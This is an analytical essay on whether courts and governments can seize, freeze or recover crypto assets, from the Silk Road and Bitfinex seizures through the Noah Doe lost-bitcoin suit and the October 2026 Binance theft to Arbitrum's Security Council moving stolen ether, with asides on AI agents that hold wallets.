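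Cleary Gottlieb's *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border* describes how customs officers in Atlanta asked a returning traveller, Samuel Tunick, for his phone passcode in January 2025. He allegedly gave them a "duress" code that erased the phone. American prosecutors have charged him with destroying property to prevent its seizure, according to SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026). Tunick is fighting the charge and argues that the seizure was unlawful. An operator could build something similar into an agent, such as an instruction to erase its key or move its funds when it detects a lawsuit. Having written the instruction in advance would be a poor defence, since Lawrence's trust also worked automatically.

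But rejecting the excuse does not transfer the asset. The Eleventh Circuit added in Lawrence's case that a judge must release a person once there is no realistic possibility that jail will make them comply. Lawrence stayed in jail for more than six years. Jail could plausibly have made him comply, because he might have had more influence than he admitted, or a trustee in Mauritius might have changed their mind. If an operator has proved that nobody can extract a key from protected hardware, jail cannot produce the key, and the court is left with compensation from whatever else the operator owns.

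Whether an operator can comply may depend on the wording of the order. An order to disclose a sealed key would fail if the operator can't read it, but an order to transfer the funds could still work. The operator may be able to tell the agent to send the money to an address the court chooses, and the hardware would sign that payment like any other. A judge who knew how the wallet was set up could also order the operator to stop funding it or to change the software that decides what the agent buys. Compliance is completely impossible only when the operator has given up the power to instruct the agent as well as the power to read its key.

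## How governments seize crypto assets, and what a ruling is worth without the key

Investigators who find a private key can send the coins to a government wallet within minutes, without the owner's cooperation. Anyone who objects then has to persuade a court to order the coins returned. A claimant who wins a judgment but has no key still can't move the coins unless someone who has the key cooperates. Both situations have come up in disputes over billions of dollars' worth of bitcoin.

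### How investigators get the key

Silk Road was an online market, mostly for illegal drugs, whose customers paid in bitcoin. On 1 October 2013, FBI agents arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht, in a San Francisco library and seized his laptop while it was unlocked. His hardware held the keys to about 144,000 bitcoin, and agents took almost 30,000 more from the site's server. The US Marshals auctioned these coins in 2014 and 2015. In November 2021, agents found the keys to another 50,000 or so on devices at the Georgia home of James Zhong, who had stolen the coins from Silk Road in 2012.

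In the Bitfinex case, the keys were stored online. A hacker had taken about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange in 2016. Investigators got a warrant for a cloud storage account belonging to Ilya Lichtenstein, and on 31 January 2022 they decrypted a file that listed about 2,000 addresses with their private keys. They used the keys to move some 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, and arrested Lichtenstein and his wife a week later. He later admitted the hack. In January 2025 prosecutors supported returning the coins themselves to Bitfinex. Because the price had risen, the coins were worth far more than a refund of their 2016 value.

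Investigators may not need to find the key if a custodian holds the assets. In November 2021 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized $6.1 million from Yevgeniy Polyanin, a Russian whom it accused of ransomware attacks. The money was in an account at the exchange FTX, so investigators needed a warrant and the company's cooperation. They didn't have to catch Polyanin, who they believed was abroad.

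In the largest case, prosecutors did not say how the US government got the keys, and nobody outside the government seems to know. On 14 October 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, over scam compounds that used forced labour. They also asked a court to order the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which the government already held. They said the coins had been in self-custody wallets and that Chen had held the keys.

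The analytics firm Arkham reported in August 2025 that someone had taken the coins, about 127,000 bitcoin, from the mining business LuBian in December 2020, apparently by guessing its keys. A 24-word seed phrase should be one of about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, a number with 78 digits. LuBian's software seems to have started from a random number of only 32 bits, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. A computer testing a million per second would try them all in about 72 minutes.

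After the 2020 transfer, the coins hardly moved until mid-2024, when they went to addresses that Arkham later attributed to the US government. A Chinese state cybersecurity agency has accused the United States of carrying out the original hack. But a thief could also have guessed the keys and later lost the coins to American agents, or Chen could have moved them himself. LuBian's weak keys explain how the coins could have left in 2020, but not how the government got the keys to the addresses where the coins sat afterwards.

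Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. This makes an American trial unlikely, but the forfeiture case can continue because it is against the bitcoin itself and doesn't require a conviction.

An ordinary AI agent is exposed to most of these methods, since its key is often on a server or in a cloud account.

### Zhimin Qian's bitcoin

Once a government can sign transactions, the remaining dispute is about who legally owns the assets. Battle Born Investments claimed 69,370 Silk Road bitcoin that the United States had taken in 2020, saying it had bought the rights to them through a bankruptcy. It lost, and in October 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear its case. Britain's dispute over Zhimin Qian's coins is much less one-sided.

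Zhimin Qian ran an investment fraud in China through a company called Lantian Gerui. More than 128,000 people put in the equivalent of £4.6 billion, although they got much of it back. She bought over 70,000 bitcoin and left China in 2017 with a laptop that held the wallet, according to the Crown Court at Southwark's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Zhimin Qian and Seng Hok Ling* (2025). British police seized wallets in searches in 2018 and found more when they arrested her in April 2024.

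Seizing the devices did not give the police technical control of the cryptocurrency. They recovered it between June 2021 and September 2025, starting more than two and a half years after the first searches. Until the police recovered the coins, anyone with a copy of the right seed phrase could have emptied the wallets. The cryptocurrency was worth about £384 million when police seized it and more than £1.5 billion by the time they had recovered it.

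The suspects provided some of the access. Seng Hok Ling, who helped Qian launder money, gave police the PIN to his phone, which led to the seed words for one of her wallets. Qian helped police access cryptocurrency from the 2024 seizure, and the judge counted this in her favour when sentencing her to 11 years and eight months. A defendant who expects a long sentence has a reason to give up a key even without a court order.

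The British authorities can now transfer about 61,000 bitcoin, but it is not settled whether they should keep it. In January 2026 the High Court declared that the Director of Public Prosecutions could recover the property, without prejudice to other people's claims. Section 281 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 allows victims to claim property that criminals took from them, or whatever it has since become. The High Court of Justice's *Order* (2026) of 9 March lists 2,594 people who had applied under this section. By July, Caixin's *U.K. Court Weighs Fate of 61,000 Bitcoins Seized in Massive Chinese Fraud* (2026) put the number of victims with a stake at 16,000.

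The victims wanted English law to apply. They argued that because their investment contracts were instruments of fraud, whoever received their payments held the money on constructive trust, meaning a court treats the recipient as holding it for the victim. They would then trace the money into whatever it bought, including bitcoin. Alternatively, they would cancel the contracts and claim a trust on that basis.

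If this argument succeeded, the victims would own a share of the coins and of the increase in their value. At Qian's average price of £301.80, £10,000 of one investor's money would have bought 33 coins, worth about $2.7 million in October 2026. An investor with only a claim for money might get £10,000 and interest. The real calculation would be messier, since Qian mixed thousands of people's payments and returned some of them. But the prosecutor Joanna Ingle, in *How we prosecuted Europe’s biggest crypto money laundering case*, puts the victims' losses at around £600 million, and the coins were worth about $5 billion in October. Somebody will therefore receive a gain much larger than the losses.

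On 12 October 2026 the High Court ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' claims, a preliminary issue it had planned to decide using a list of assumed facts. The ruling did not settle whether Chinese law makes the victims owners of the coins or only creditors, which of them can prove what they paid, or who gets any surplus. The March order provided for a further evidence deadline and hearing after the court chose the governing law.

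Lantian Gerui may also have a claim. The court appointed receivers to pursue whatever rights the company has. Caixin's *Qian Zhimin Bitcoin Case* (2026) notes, however, that the judge did so only "by a fine margin" and did not find that the company was entitled to the coins. If the Tianjin court's confiscation case succeeds, it would give China an argument that the British courts would still have to rule on.

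None of these people has to find a key, because a British official can sign a transfer the same day if the High Court eventually rules for the victims. Yuen has a much simpler claim to his bitcoin, but he has not found anyone both able and willing to sign a transfer of it.

### The Noah Doe lawsuit

A plaintiff calling himself Noah Doe has asked a New York court for title to bitcoin that he cannot move and never owned. He and two anonymous Wyoming companies sued in March 2026, and on 1 May they expanded the case to 39,069 dormant addresses. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a crypto company, found that the addresses held about 3.8 million bitcoin in late May, worth $293.5 billion. That is almost a fifth of all the bitcoin in existence.

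The suit relies on New York's lost-property statute, Article 7-B of the Personal Property Law. Someone who finds property worth $20 or more must return it or give it to the police. If no owner comes forward during a waiting period, the finder can take title. The police hold property worth less than $100 for three months and property worth $5,000 or more for three years. If the property is worth less than $10, the finder can take title after one year without going to the police, as long as he has made a reasonable effort to find the owner.

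Noah Doe says he developed an algorithm to identify abandoned addresses by looking for self-custody addresses that had been inactive for at least five years, even when the price rose sharply. He took USB drives listing the addresses to a Manhattan police station. In the summer of 2025, his side sent every address a notice in a small Bitcoin transaction, issued a press release and gave owners 90 days to respond. The plaintiffs dropped about 424 addresses that showed activity on the blockchain and treated silence from the rest as abandonment.

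They also rely on an unnamed expert who valued each address at less than $10, because anyone who finds one is so unlikely to recover the coins. The median address holds 50 bitcoin, worth about $3.86 million in May. For a chance of recovering that much to be worth less than $10, the chance must be below

10 / 3,860,000,

or about one in 386,000. That may be generous to a stranger who doesn't have the key. But a safe containing $3.86 million isn't worth $10 just because the person who finds it doesn't know the combination. At market value, the three-year period would apply, and even the earliest finds would not qualify until about January 2028.

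The theory of abandonment also has serious problems, though the valuation is easier to attack. In Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026), David Zaslowsky explains that abandonment usually requires an intention to give up ownership, and that the owner of an inactive wallet may have lost the key, died or simply be waiting. Zaslowsky also doubts that searching a public ledger counts as finding anything. The plaintiffs never had the coins, so they couldn't hand them to the police or return them to an owner who asked.

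Dormant bank accounts are a better comparison for the plaintiffs than lost jewellery, because American states presume that an owner has abandoned an account after several years of inactivity. But the money then goes to the state, which keeps it for the owner to reclaim, and not to a stranger who noticed the account.

The list of addresses makes the theory harder to defend. One address holds nearly 80,000 bitcoin that a hacker stole from the exchange Mt. Gox, whose victims have spent years trying to recover their losses. Another holds 2,131 bitcoin and is a "burn" address, designed to have no private key. Title to those coins would give legal control without technical control, since nobody could ever move them. Roughly 22,000 addresses, with 1.1 million bitcoin, probably belong to Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. The list also includes 16,350 of the 16,404 addresses that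 Craig Wright once swore were his, though there is no evidence that he is behind this suit.

### Can anyone sue an address?

By mid-April a judge had allowed the plaintiffs to serve court papers over the Bitcoin network. In May they sent each address 546 satoshis, about 42 cents, with a link to the papers. Galaxy Research confirmed that all 39,069 payments arrived but doubts that many owners saw the link, because most Bitcoin wallet software doesn't display such messages and often hides tiny payments as spam. Courts have approved similar notices on Ethereum, where wallets usually show recipients new tokens.

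The man who swore he had served the papers gave his name as Carlos J. Voltron. The only notable match Galaxy Research found for the name was a 2008 article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. If the name is false, an owner could later ask the court to throw out any judgment that depends on his affidavit.

Nobody seemed likely to oppose the suit until 29 May, when Ian Cohen, a New York lawyer, asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief, an argument from someone who is not a party. On 4 June Justice Kathy King halted the case, including any attempt to win by default, until a hearing on 14 July, as Parameter's *Judge Halts $234 Billion Bitcoin (BTC) Wallet Claim Case in New York* reports. The plaintiffs asked her to lift the stay. Cohen replied in a second filing on 19 June, which TFTC describes, that losing a key is not abandonment and that the statute covers physical objects.

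Soon afterwards, a defendant calling himself John Doe 33 said he controlled one of the addresses. He moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that nobody can sue an address because it is a string of data. PYMNTS's *Dormant Bitcoin Address Reawakens During Crypto Lawsuit* (2026) also quotes Edwin Mata, a lawyer who runs a crypto company. Mata thinks that the court can decide who has rights in intangible property, but that copying public addresses to a drive does not make them found property.

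The motion is less decisive than it sounds, because American courts do hear cases against things. The defendant in the Prince Group forfeiture is the bitcoin itself, and a sum of USDC is a named defendant in the New York Supreme Court case *LCX AG v. 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022). But in both cases, someone within the court's reach could control the asset. The US government held the Prince Group coins, and the LCX plaintiff also sued Circle. The Noah Doe plaintiffs have put neither the coins nor anyone able to freeze them before the court. They could reply that "John Doe" means the unknown person behind each address, as "persons unknown" does in England. They would then need to show that their 42-cent message gave that person fair notice.

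Some of the supposedly abandoned coins have moved. Several listed addresses had sent bitcoin by early June. On 4 July another sent $1.88 million, its first outgoing payment since August 2011. On 16 November an address dating from 2011 moved 75 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *New York Lawsuit Lists Bitcoin (BTC) Address That Sent 75 BTC* (2026). A transfer proves that somebody has the key, though that person could be a thief rather than the owner. This is a problem for the plaintiffs, who removed other addresses from their list because somebody had the key.

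As of 18 November, EconoTimes still described the plaintiffs as asking the court to rule on their rights. The June stay prevented the quick default judgment that had once seemed likely, but left open whether the lost-property statute can apply to bitcoin.

### Title to the coins, but not to the hard drive

James Howells has a much more natural claim to his bitcoin than Noah Doe, because he mined it. In 2013 a hard drive with the key to about 8,000 coins went to a landfill in Newport, Wales. He sued the city council for permission to dig it up or for compensation. In January 2025 a High Court judge dismissed the claim before trial, holding that it had no realistic prospect of success (*Howells v Newport City Council*). Under the Control of Pollution Act 1974, rubbish delivered to the council's site, including the drive, became the council's property. The Court of Appeal refused him permission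 to appeal that March.

The council acquired the hard drive but not the bitcoin, which was never stored on it. Howells can still say that the coins are his, but only the drive might let him move them, and the council doesn't want to look for it. If the drive is unreadable after more than a decade underground, digging it up wouldn't help.

### The morning after a victory

Even if the New York court gave Noah Doe and the companies everything they asked for, they could not move any of the coins, because they would not have the keys and bitcoin has no issuer to replace the coins. The plaintiffs could ask the court to order the key holders to sign a transfer, but they don't know who the key holders are or whether they are alive.

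The plaintiffs could send the judgment to every large exchange and custodian. A company that received coins from a listed address might freeze them to avoid a lawsuit, even though the judgment would not order it to do so, since it is not a party to the case. The plaintiffs could then ask a court for an injunction and eventually for the coins. Galaxy Research thinks this is the real value of a win. If 1% of the listed bitcoin reached an exchange that cooperated, the plaintiffs would have a claim to about 38,000 coins, worth $2.9 billion at May's price.

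They could also sell shares in the claim without waiting for any coins to move. One of the Wyoming companies had transferred 17.7% of its interest to the other before the suit began.

An owner whose coins got stuck at an exchange would have a good chance of undoing the judgment. In New York, a defendant who didn't receive the papers in person can generally raise a defence within a year of learning of a judgment, up to five years after its entry. Signing a message with the private key would prove control without moving any coins. But the owner would have to hire lawyers and probably reveal that they are rich, and some might settle to avoid that. Noah Doe sued under a pseudonym because he feared that criminals would attack him for his bitcoin, but a win would push the actual key holders to identify themselves.

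Owners could avoid exchanges that honour the judgment and sell to a private buyer instead. Article 12 would protect that buyer if they acted in good faith and had no notice of the plaintiffs' claim. The plaintiffs can't use the same rule because they have never had control of the assets. Publicity about the lawsuit helps the plaintiffs, because a buyer who has read about it will find it harder to deny having notice.

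A practical attack on Bitcoin's signatures would make the judgment far more useful. Many of the oldest addresses have visible public keys, so a plaintiff with such an attack could take the coins held there. This would look like theft without title, but a New York judgment would let the plaintiffs say they were collecting their own property. The original owners would then have to get the judgment overturned before they could recover anything.

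A creditor of an AI agent's operator could win a much stronger judgment than Noah Doe, because an unpaid debt is easier to prove than abandonment. But if the operator had vanished and left the agent running with bitcoin, the creditor would still have to wait for the agent to send coins to a company that obeys court orders, which might never happen.

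## The Binance theft of October 2026: which stolen assets a court could reach

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in crypto assets from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*, reports that TRM Labs ranks it as the largest crypto theft on record, ahead of the $1.5 billion taken from Bybit. The hackers took both bitcoin, which nobody can freeze, and tokens that their issuers can freeze. The theft is a fairer test of what courts can reach than comparing Yuen's bitcoin with another victim's USDC, because the thief, the victim and the date are the same for every asset.

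The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, according to The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). The thieves are therefore beyond a court's reach, and any assets it recovers will probably come through someone else.

### The first five weeks

The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) quotes a Secret Service official as saying that investigators identified and froze stolen funds within minutes. The Secret Service can't add an address to Circle's or Tether's blocklist, so investigators presumably contacted companies that could freeze the assets. Circle did most of its freezing within days, and Thompson puts its total at about $1.1 billion by late November. Tether has said it froze about $1.5 billion.

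On 12 November, two weeks after the theft, the Justice Department announced that a court had authorised it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. On 18 November the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial centre that applies English common law, issued two orders at Binance's request. On 23 November the Justice Department began a case seeking forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion.

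The Abu Dhabi court was due to reconsider one of its two orders on 1 December. That day, Binance's lawyers sent notice of both orders to more than 23,000 bitcoin addresses. The largest holdings of stolen bitcoin had still not moved the next morning.

### Counting the frozen money once

The published figures overlap heavily. Greig (2026) explains in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that the $1.2 billion the US had restrained was part of $2.7 billion that several crypto platforms had frozen. The forfeiture case covers assets that the government had already restrained. Thompson identifies them as USDC at 36 addresses, so they are largely the tokens included in Circle's total. Adding the US seizure, the forfeiture claim, Circle's freeze, Tether's freeze and Binance's overall figure of $2.85 billion gives about $7.8 billion, which is more than the hackers stole.

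According to the Justice Department's total, the most recent official one, over $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned by 23 November. That is about 46% of the theft. Tether and Circle account for roughly $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion, or nine-tenths. The other $300 million or so was stopped at exchanges, at smaller issuers or on the networks themselves.

Thompson also cites an estimate by Elliptic, another analytics firm, that $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the theft. At least $247 million of this had gone through mixers or "coinjoins", which combine many people's coins to hide where each came from. About $1 billion is in neither the frozen total nor Elliptic's estimate. The hackers may have laundered it, but the fall in crypto prices since October may explain some of the gap.

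### What the Abu Dhabi court ordered

One of the two orders is titled "Worldwide Freezing Injunction and Information Order" (Lyon, 2026, *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*). It is directed at the alleged thieves and covers assets worth up to $6.5 billion, slightly more than the estimated loss, perhaps to allow for interest and legal costs. The order isn't limited to the stolen assets, so if one of the hackers turned out to have a bank account in Singapore, Binance could try to use the order against that too. A Singapore court would probably have to make its own order first.

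The "Proprietary Injunction and Delivery Up Order" covers the stolen assets themselves and requires whoever has them to surrender them. The injunction also binds 18 companies that the court does not accuse of wrongdoing. CoinLab names only two of them, Circle and World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto business behind the stablecoin USD1. The companies must keep the tokens frozen and may not lend them, swap them or mix them with other assets. The ban on mixing matters because Binance claims to own particular tokens, which is harder to prove once nobody can tell the stolen tokens from the rest.

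Tether is not one of the 18. A spokesperson said Tether would work directly with Binance to reissue the tokens, in consultation with the authorities. Binance may therefore recover the largest block of frozen money without the Abu Dhabi court issuing an order against Tether.

The court set the 1 December hearing to decide whether the proprietary injunction should continue, and on what terms. Such a hearing gives the companies a chance to object, which they may not have had when the judge made the first order.

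### Serving papers on a bitcoin address

Nobody knows anything about the hackers except their blockchain addresses, so the court let Binance serve the order by sending each address a transaction "of nil value" with a notice attached in English, Korean and Chinese. Slashdot's *Binance Serves North Korean Hackers a Court Order* (2026) quotes this part of the order and a long analysis by the news site CoinDesk.

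On Bitcoin, the transactions did carry a little value, because the network's nodes by default do not relay payments below a certain minimum. Each transaction paid its recipients between 294 and 546 satoshis, or 18 to 33 cents, and had an extra output worth nothing that held a link to the court papers. The lawyers tested the method on 20 addresses, then sent payments to another 23,424 in 12 batches. In total, this cost about $5,800, or 25 cents an address. The link leads to roughly 160 pages of documents, according to CoinLab's *Binance serves court notices to 23,000+ bitcoin addresses* (2026).

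The notice warns that anyone who disobeys may be in contempt of court, but this is unlikely to deter North Korean hackers, and they may not open the link. As Lyon points out, thieves also use tiny payments. A thief sends one from an address that closely resembles an address the victim often pays, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong one from their transaction history. Cautious people learn to ignore such payments, and a genuine court notice sent the same way looks much like them.

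CoinDesk found that 22,122 of the 23,444 addresses, about 94%, were empty before the notices arrived. Sending a notice to an empty address makes more sense if it is meant for exchanges rather than only for the thief. A compliance officer who traces a customer's deposit backwards may find the notice at an address the coins passed through months earlier.

CoinLab argues that exchanges, custodians and payment companies can no longer easily claim that they didn't know about the order. The notices could also weaken a private buyer's later claim to have bought the coins innocently. Courts would still have to decide whether a message on the ledger counts as notice to someone who never looked for it.

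Noah Doe's side used the same technique, but treated an owner's silence as evidence that the coins were abandoned. Binance's claim is based on the theft, so it doesn't depend on the hackers' silence.

### A list of addresses that changes

The Abu Dhabi order comes with a list of about 26,000 addresses. This is compatible with the 23,444 notices if the other 2,500 or so addresses are on networks other than Bitcoin. Malinga reports that the hackers attacked wallets on 10 networks, while Radar Digital's *Binance obtains US$ 6.5 billion court order via blockchain* (2026) gives 11 networks and 192 types of asset. Thompson's figure of 18 blockchains for the frozen USDC alone suggests that the hackers spread their tokens more widely after the theft, although the reports may count networks differently.

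The reports also conflict on whether the court had granted the freezing order. EconoTimes' *Binance Seeks Global Freeze Order for 23,444 Addresses Holding 21,543 Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) said on 1 December that Binance was still seeking it. But Varghese's *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* had reported in November that the court had granted it, and the notices link to an order dated 18 November.

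The hackers can empty a listed address into a new one at any time, so a fixed list would soon be useless. Gibson Dunn, the law firm acting for Binance, calls the list in this case a "living list" and says that updates will let businesses freeze the assets even as the hackers move them. Without updates, Binance might have to go back to the judge each time the assets moved.

If the lawyers update the list once a day and the hackers move some coins every hour, the list could be 24 transfers out of date when the coins reach an exchange. The exchange can still identify the coins as stolen if it can trace the deposit back to any address on the list. A mixer can break this chain of transfers, however, and Greig reports that security firms have seen North Korean and other groups use new, automated methods to launder the Binance money.

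Adding addresses quickly also makes mistakes more likely. A new address might belong to a trader who bought the coins without knowing their history, or to a service that pools thousands of customers' money. If Binance's lawyers can add an address without a judge reviewing it first, the order would have some of the speed of an issuer's blocklist and some of the same risks. An innocent owner might learn of the problem only when an exchange refuses a deposit.

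### What happened to each kind of asset

| Asset | Who could stop a transfer | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| USDT | Tether | About $1.5 billion frozen, which Tether plans to reissue with Binance |
| USDC | Circle | About $1.1 billion frozen, subject to the Abu Dhabi injunction and the US forfeiture case |
| Balances at exchanges | The exchange | Some frozen, but no separate total |
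| Ether and other networks' own coins | Usually nobody, unless those who run the network intervene | Some swapped for bitcoin, and no separate total frozen |
| Bitcoin | Nobody | About 21,543 coins at the addresses that received notices |

Of the bitcoin, 18,270 coins are in the 19 wallets that received them immediately after the theft. CoinDesk confirmed that they were still unspent early on 2 December, when they were worth about $1.1 billion. The rest was spread across about 1,300 other addresses that still had a balance, an average of roughly 2.5 bitcoin each. The thieves got most of it later by exchanging stolen ether and tokens through THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains using pools of money that its users deposit.

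Binance can probably claim the bitcoin that the thieves bought with stolen ether, as well as the bitcoin they stole, because English property law lets an owner trace value into whatever a thief exchanges it for. Alternatively, it could claim the stolen ether that went to THORChain's pools. But the people who deposited money in those pools gave up bitcoin for that ether, and those who didn't know about the theft might have a defence as innocent buyers. Binance therefore has a strong claim against the thieves but can't reach them. It might be able to reach the depositors, though that claim is weaker.

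Networks whose operators can override a transfer are harder to judge. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze stolen funds in an earlier case. In the Binance theft, such networks can't have stopped much more than $300 million, which is what remains of the official total after subtracting Tether's and Circle's freezes. They may have stopped far less, because the $300 million also includes anything stopped by exchanges and other issuers.

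If Elliptic's estimate includes the bitcoin, the wallets linked to the thieves also held around $1 billion in other assets that nobody had frozen. Bitcoin is one of many assets without a controlling party. Ether has no issuer, and the issuers of many smaller tokens never built in a way to freeze them.

### Companies acted first and the court followed

The issuers of USDT and USDC froze stolen tokens without waiting for a court to decide who owned them. The Abu Dhabi orders came 20 days after the theft, which would have been far too late for a freeze. Even without that delay, the hackers converted about $234 million of USDT into other assets before Tether could stop them.

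Legal pressure was still present at the beginning. When Tether and Circle heard about the theft, they were dealing with a Secret Service that calls within minutes, an American law that would soon require stablecoin issuers to obey lawful orders, and the prospect of an investigation if they let North Korea cash out. An official told reporters that the Justice Department had used its expertise to halt "about half" of the breach. The share was closer to 43% on the figures available that day, and the companies made the changes on the blockchain. But they might have acted more slowly if the government had had no power over them.

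The court mattered more once the tokens were frozen. Circle says that its freeze does not determine who owns the tokens. According to Binance, some of the companies that froze assets want a judge's order before handing them over. Their caution is reasonable. An issuer can lift a mistaken freeze, but if it pays $100 million to the wrong claimant, it may have to pay again. A court order gives the company a defence if someone else later makes a better claim.

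An injunction also bars a company that has already frozen assets from releasing them. Without one, Circle could unfreeze an address, or an exchange could release an account after its customer complained. CoinLab's reports don't suggest that any of the 18 companies planned to do so, so it is hard to say how many tokens stayed frozen because of the Abu Dhabi order.

Circle may also have to satisfy an American court. A conflict looks less likely than it would between rival claimants, because the Justice Department describes its forfeiture case as part of an effort to help Binance recover the money. Binance also says that it has covered the losses and that its customers have lost nothing. If it hadn't covered them, millions of customers might be claiming the same frozen tokens, and a company that wanted to return the tokens would have much more trouble working out who should get them.

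Even an injunction issued on the morning of the theft would not have stopped any transfer of the 18,270 bitcoin, and no company could have frozen the coins while lawyers prepared the injunction.

### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Billions of dollars were frozen in assets that had an issuer, while no bitcoin was frozen on its own network. This is what one would expect if the outcome depended only on who controlled each asset, but the hackers also knew which assets could be frozen and acted on it. They had reason to get rid of stablecoins quickly but could take their time with bitcoin. The 19 wallets may be untouched because exchanges are watching them, or because coins that nobody can freeze are a good place to leave money while attention fades.

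The hackers' choices also distort the figures for issuers. Tether's $1.5 billion leaves out whatever the hackers exchanged in time. They are known to have swapped $234 million, so Tether caught at most 87% of the USDT that passed through their hands, and the true share could be much lower. A better measure would start with how much of each asset the hackers held in the first hour and follow each amount from there.

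The size of the theft also limits the comparison, because few victims have help from Gibson Dunn, the FBI and a regulator in Abu Dhabi. The Wisconsin scam victim got a freeze but had far more trouble getting his money back. The result for bitcoin is easier to generalise, since even a victim with all that help couldn't freeze it.

An AI agent with USDC could swap it for bitcoin in seconds if its wallet allowed this. It might do so without being dishonest, for example because its operator had told it to hold whichever asset was cheapest to use. If the wallet let the agent pay suppliers but blocked exchanges of USDC for assets without an issuer, Circle could still freeze the USDC, at least until someone with the power to change the wallet's rules removed the restriction.

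## Can courts reach networks run by groups and software nobody can change?

The power to change a wallet's rules is one form of upgrade power, the ability to change or override a smart contract or network after launch. A company may hold this power alone, a committee may share it, or thousands of people may have to agree to any change. For some programs, nobody holds it any longer. These differences matter to anyone trying to recover funds from an AI agent, because people who can rewrite the ledger don't need the agent's private key to move the money.

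### How Arbitrum moved ether without the key

Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether people have locked up to earn rewards. A bridge lets holders move rsETH between blockchains by locking tokens on one and releasing matching tokens on another. Kelp had set up its bridge so that a single verifier could confirm that the matching tokens existed. On 18 April 2026, attackers got that verifier to confirm a fake message and received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, nominally worth about $292 million. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* explains that the attackers then used the tokens as collateral at Aave and other lending services to borrow about $236 million of ether.

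Roughly 30,766 of that ether, worth $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and reports the results back to it. Arbitrum has a Security Council of 12 people, any nine of whom can change its core contracts immediately. On 21 April the council did the following, by its own account in *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026):

1. It upgraded the "inbox", the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, by adding a function that could impersonate a sender.
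2. It used the function to send Arbitrum a message that appeared to come from the attackers' address and transferred the ether to a new address.
3. It restored the original inbox.

The council combined the steps in one transaction, so either all of them would happen or none would. The attackers still had their private key but no longer had the ether. The first premise of the argument that key holders govern is that an asset moves only when someone supplies a valid signature. That premise needs a qualification on Arbitrum, where nine council members' signatures can take the place of the owner's.

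Arbitrum's token holders would have to vote to release the ether. They form Arbitrum DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation, which is a group that governs software or funds by such votes. Many of them thanked the council, but several asked for rules. One asked whether the authorities have to request an intervention and what would prevent abuse. Another, Robby Greenfield, thought the council had done the right thing but pointed out that nothing stops it from using this power for purposes other than recovering stolen money.

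A committee with this much power is also a target for deception. Before the Kelp theft, thieves posing as a trading firm befriended contributors to Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. They met the contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to look genuine. According to Travers Smith, they eventually got the equivalent of a signed blank cheque from Drift's security council, and on 1 April they took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

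### The creditors of North Korea

Arbitrum DAO began voting on 30 April on a proposal to send the ether to DeFi United, a relief fund for people who lost money because of the theft. The following evening, lawyers for people who hold American court judgments against North Korea, the suspected thief, served the DAO with a restraining notice. Two of these people, Han Kim and Yong Kim, are relatives of a South Korean minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed. They won $330 million in 2015. Two other judgments in the notice bring the total to about $877 million before interest. The ether would cover about 8% of that.

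Bankless' *Arbitrum Faces Restraining Order as North Korea Victims Target Seized KelpDAO Funds* reports that the lawyers mailed copies to the legal entities behind the DAO, the members of the Security Council and large token holders. They also posted the notice on Arbitrum's public forum, in the thread about releasing the ether. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, told readers there that a federal court in New York had authorised the service.

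No judge had decided that the ether belonged to North Korea. In New York, a creditor's lawyer can sign a restraining notice, which forbids anyone holding the debtor's property from transferring it for up to a year. Disobeying the notice is contempt of court. If the property turns out to belong to someone else, the creditor is liable for the harm the restraint caused. According to ForkLog, the court papers classified the DAO as a general partnership. If that classification is correct, token holders could be personally liable for the DAO's debts, because general partners can be liable for a partnership's debts.

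Aave's American company, Aave LLC, asked the court to throw out the notice. It argued that the ether belonged to Aave's users, that a thief doesn't come to own property by holding it for a few hours, and that the evidence of North Korean involvement was conjecture from the internet. DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void ‘catastrophic’ restraining order* also quotes the company's warning that nobody would stop a theft "if the reward for being a Good Samaritan was a legal battle".

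The creditors' claim is stronger than it first looks because the attack may count as fraud rather than theft. A thief ordinarily gets no title to stolen goods, but someone who tricks an owner into handing over goods may get a title that lasts until the owner cancels it. The attackers borrowed ether under Aave's normal rules, using worthless collateral, rather than copying its keys. If a court calls this fraud, North Korea may have acquired an interest in the ether that its creditors can seize. Otherwise, they probably have nothing to seize.

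Judge Margaret Garnett first addressed where the ether should be held in the meantime. On 8 May she changed the notice so that the DAO could vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC. Voting or taking part in the transfer would not violate the notice, but Aave LLC would have to obey it once the ether arrived. She did not rule on Aave's demand that the creditors post a $300 million bond, according to yyctrader in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

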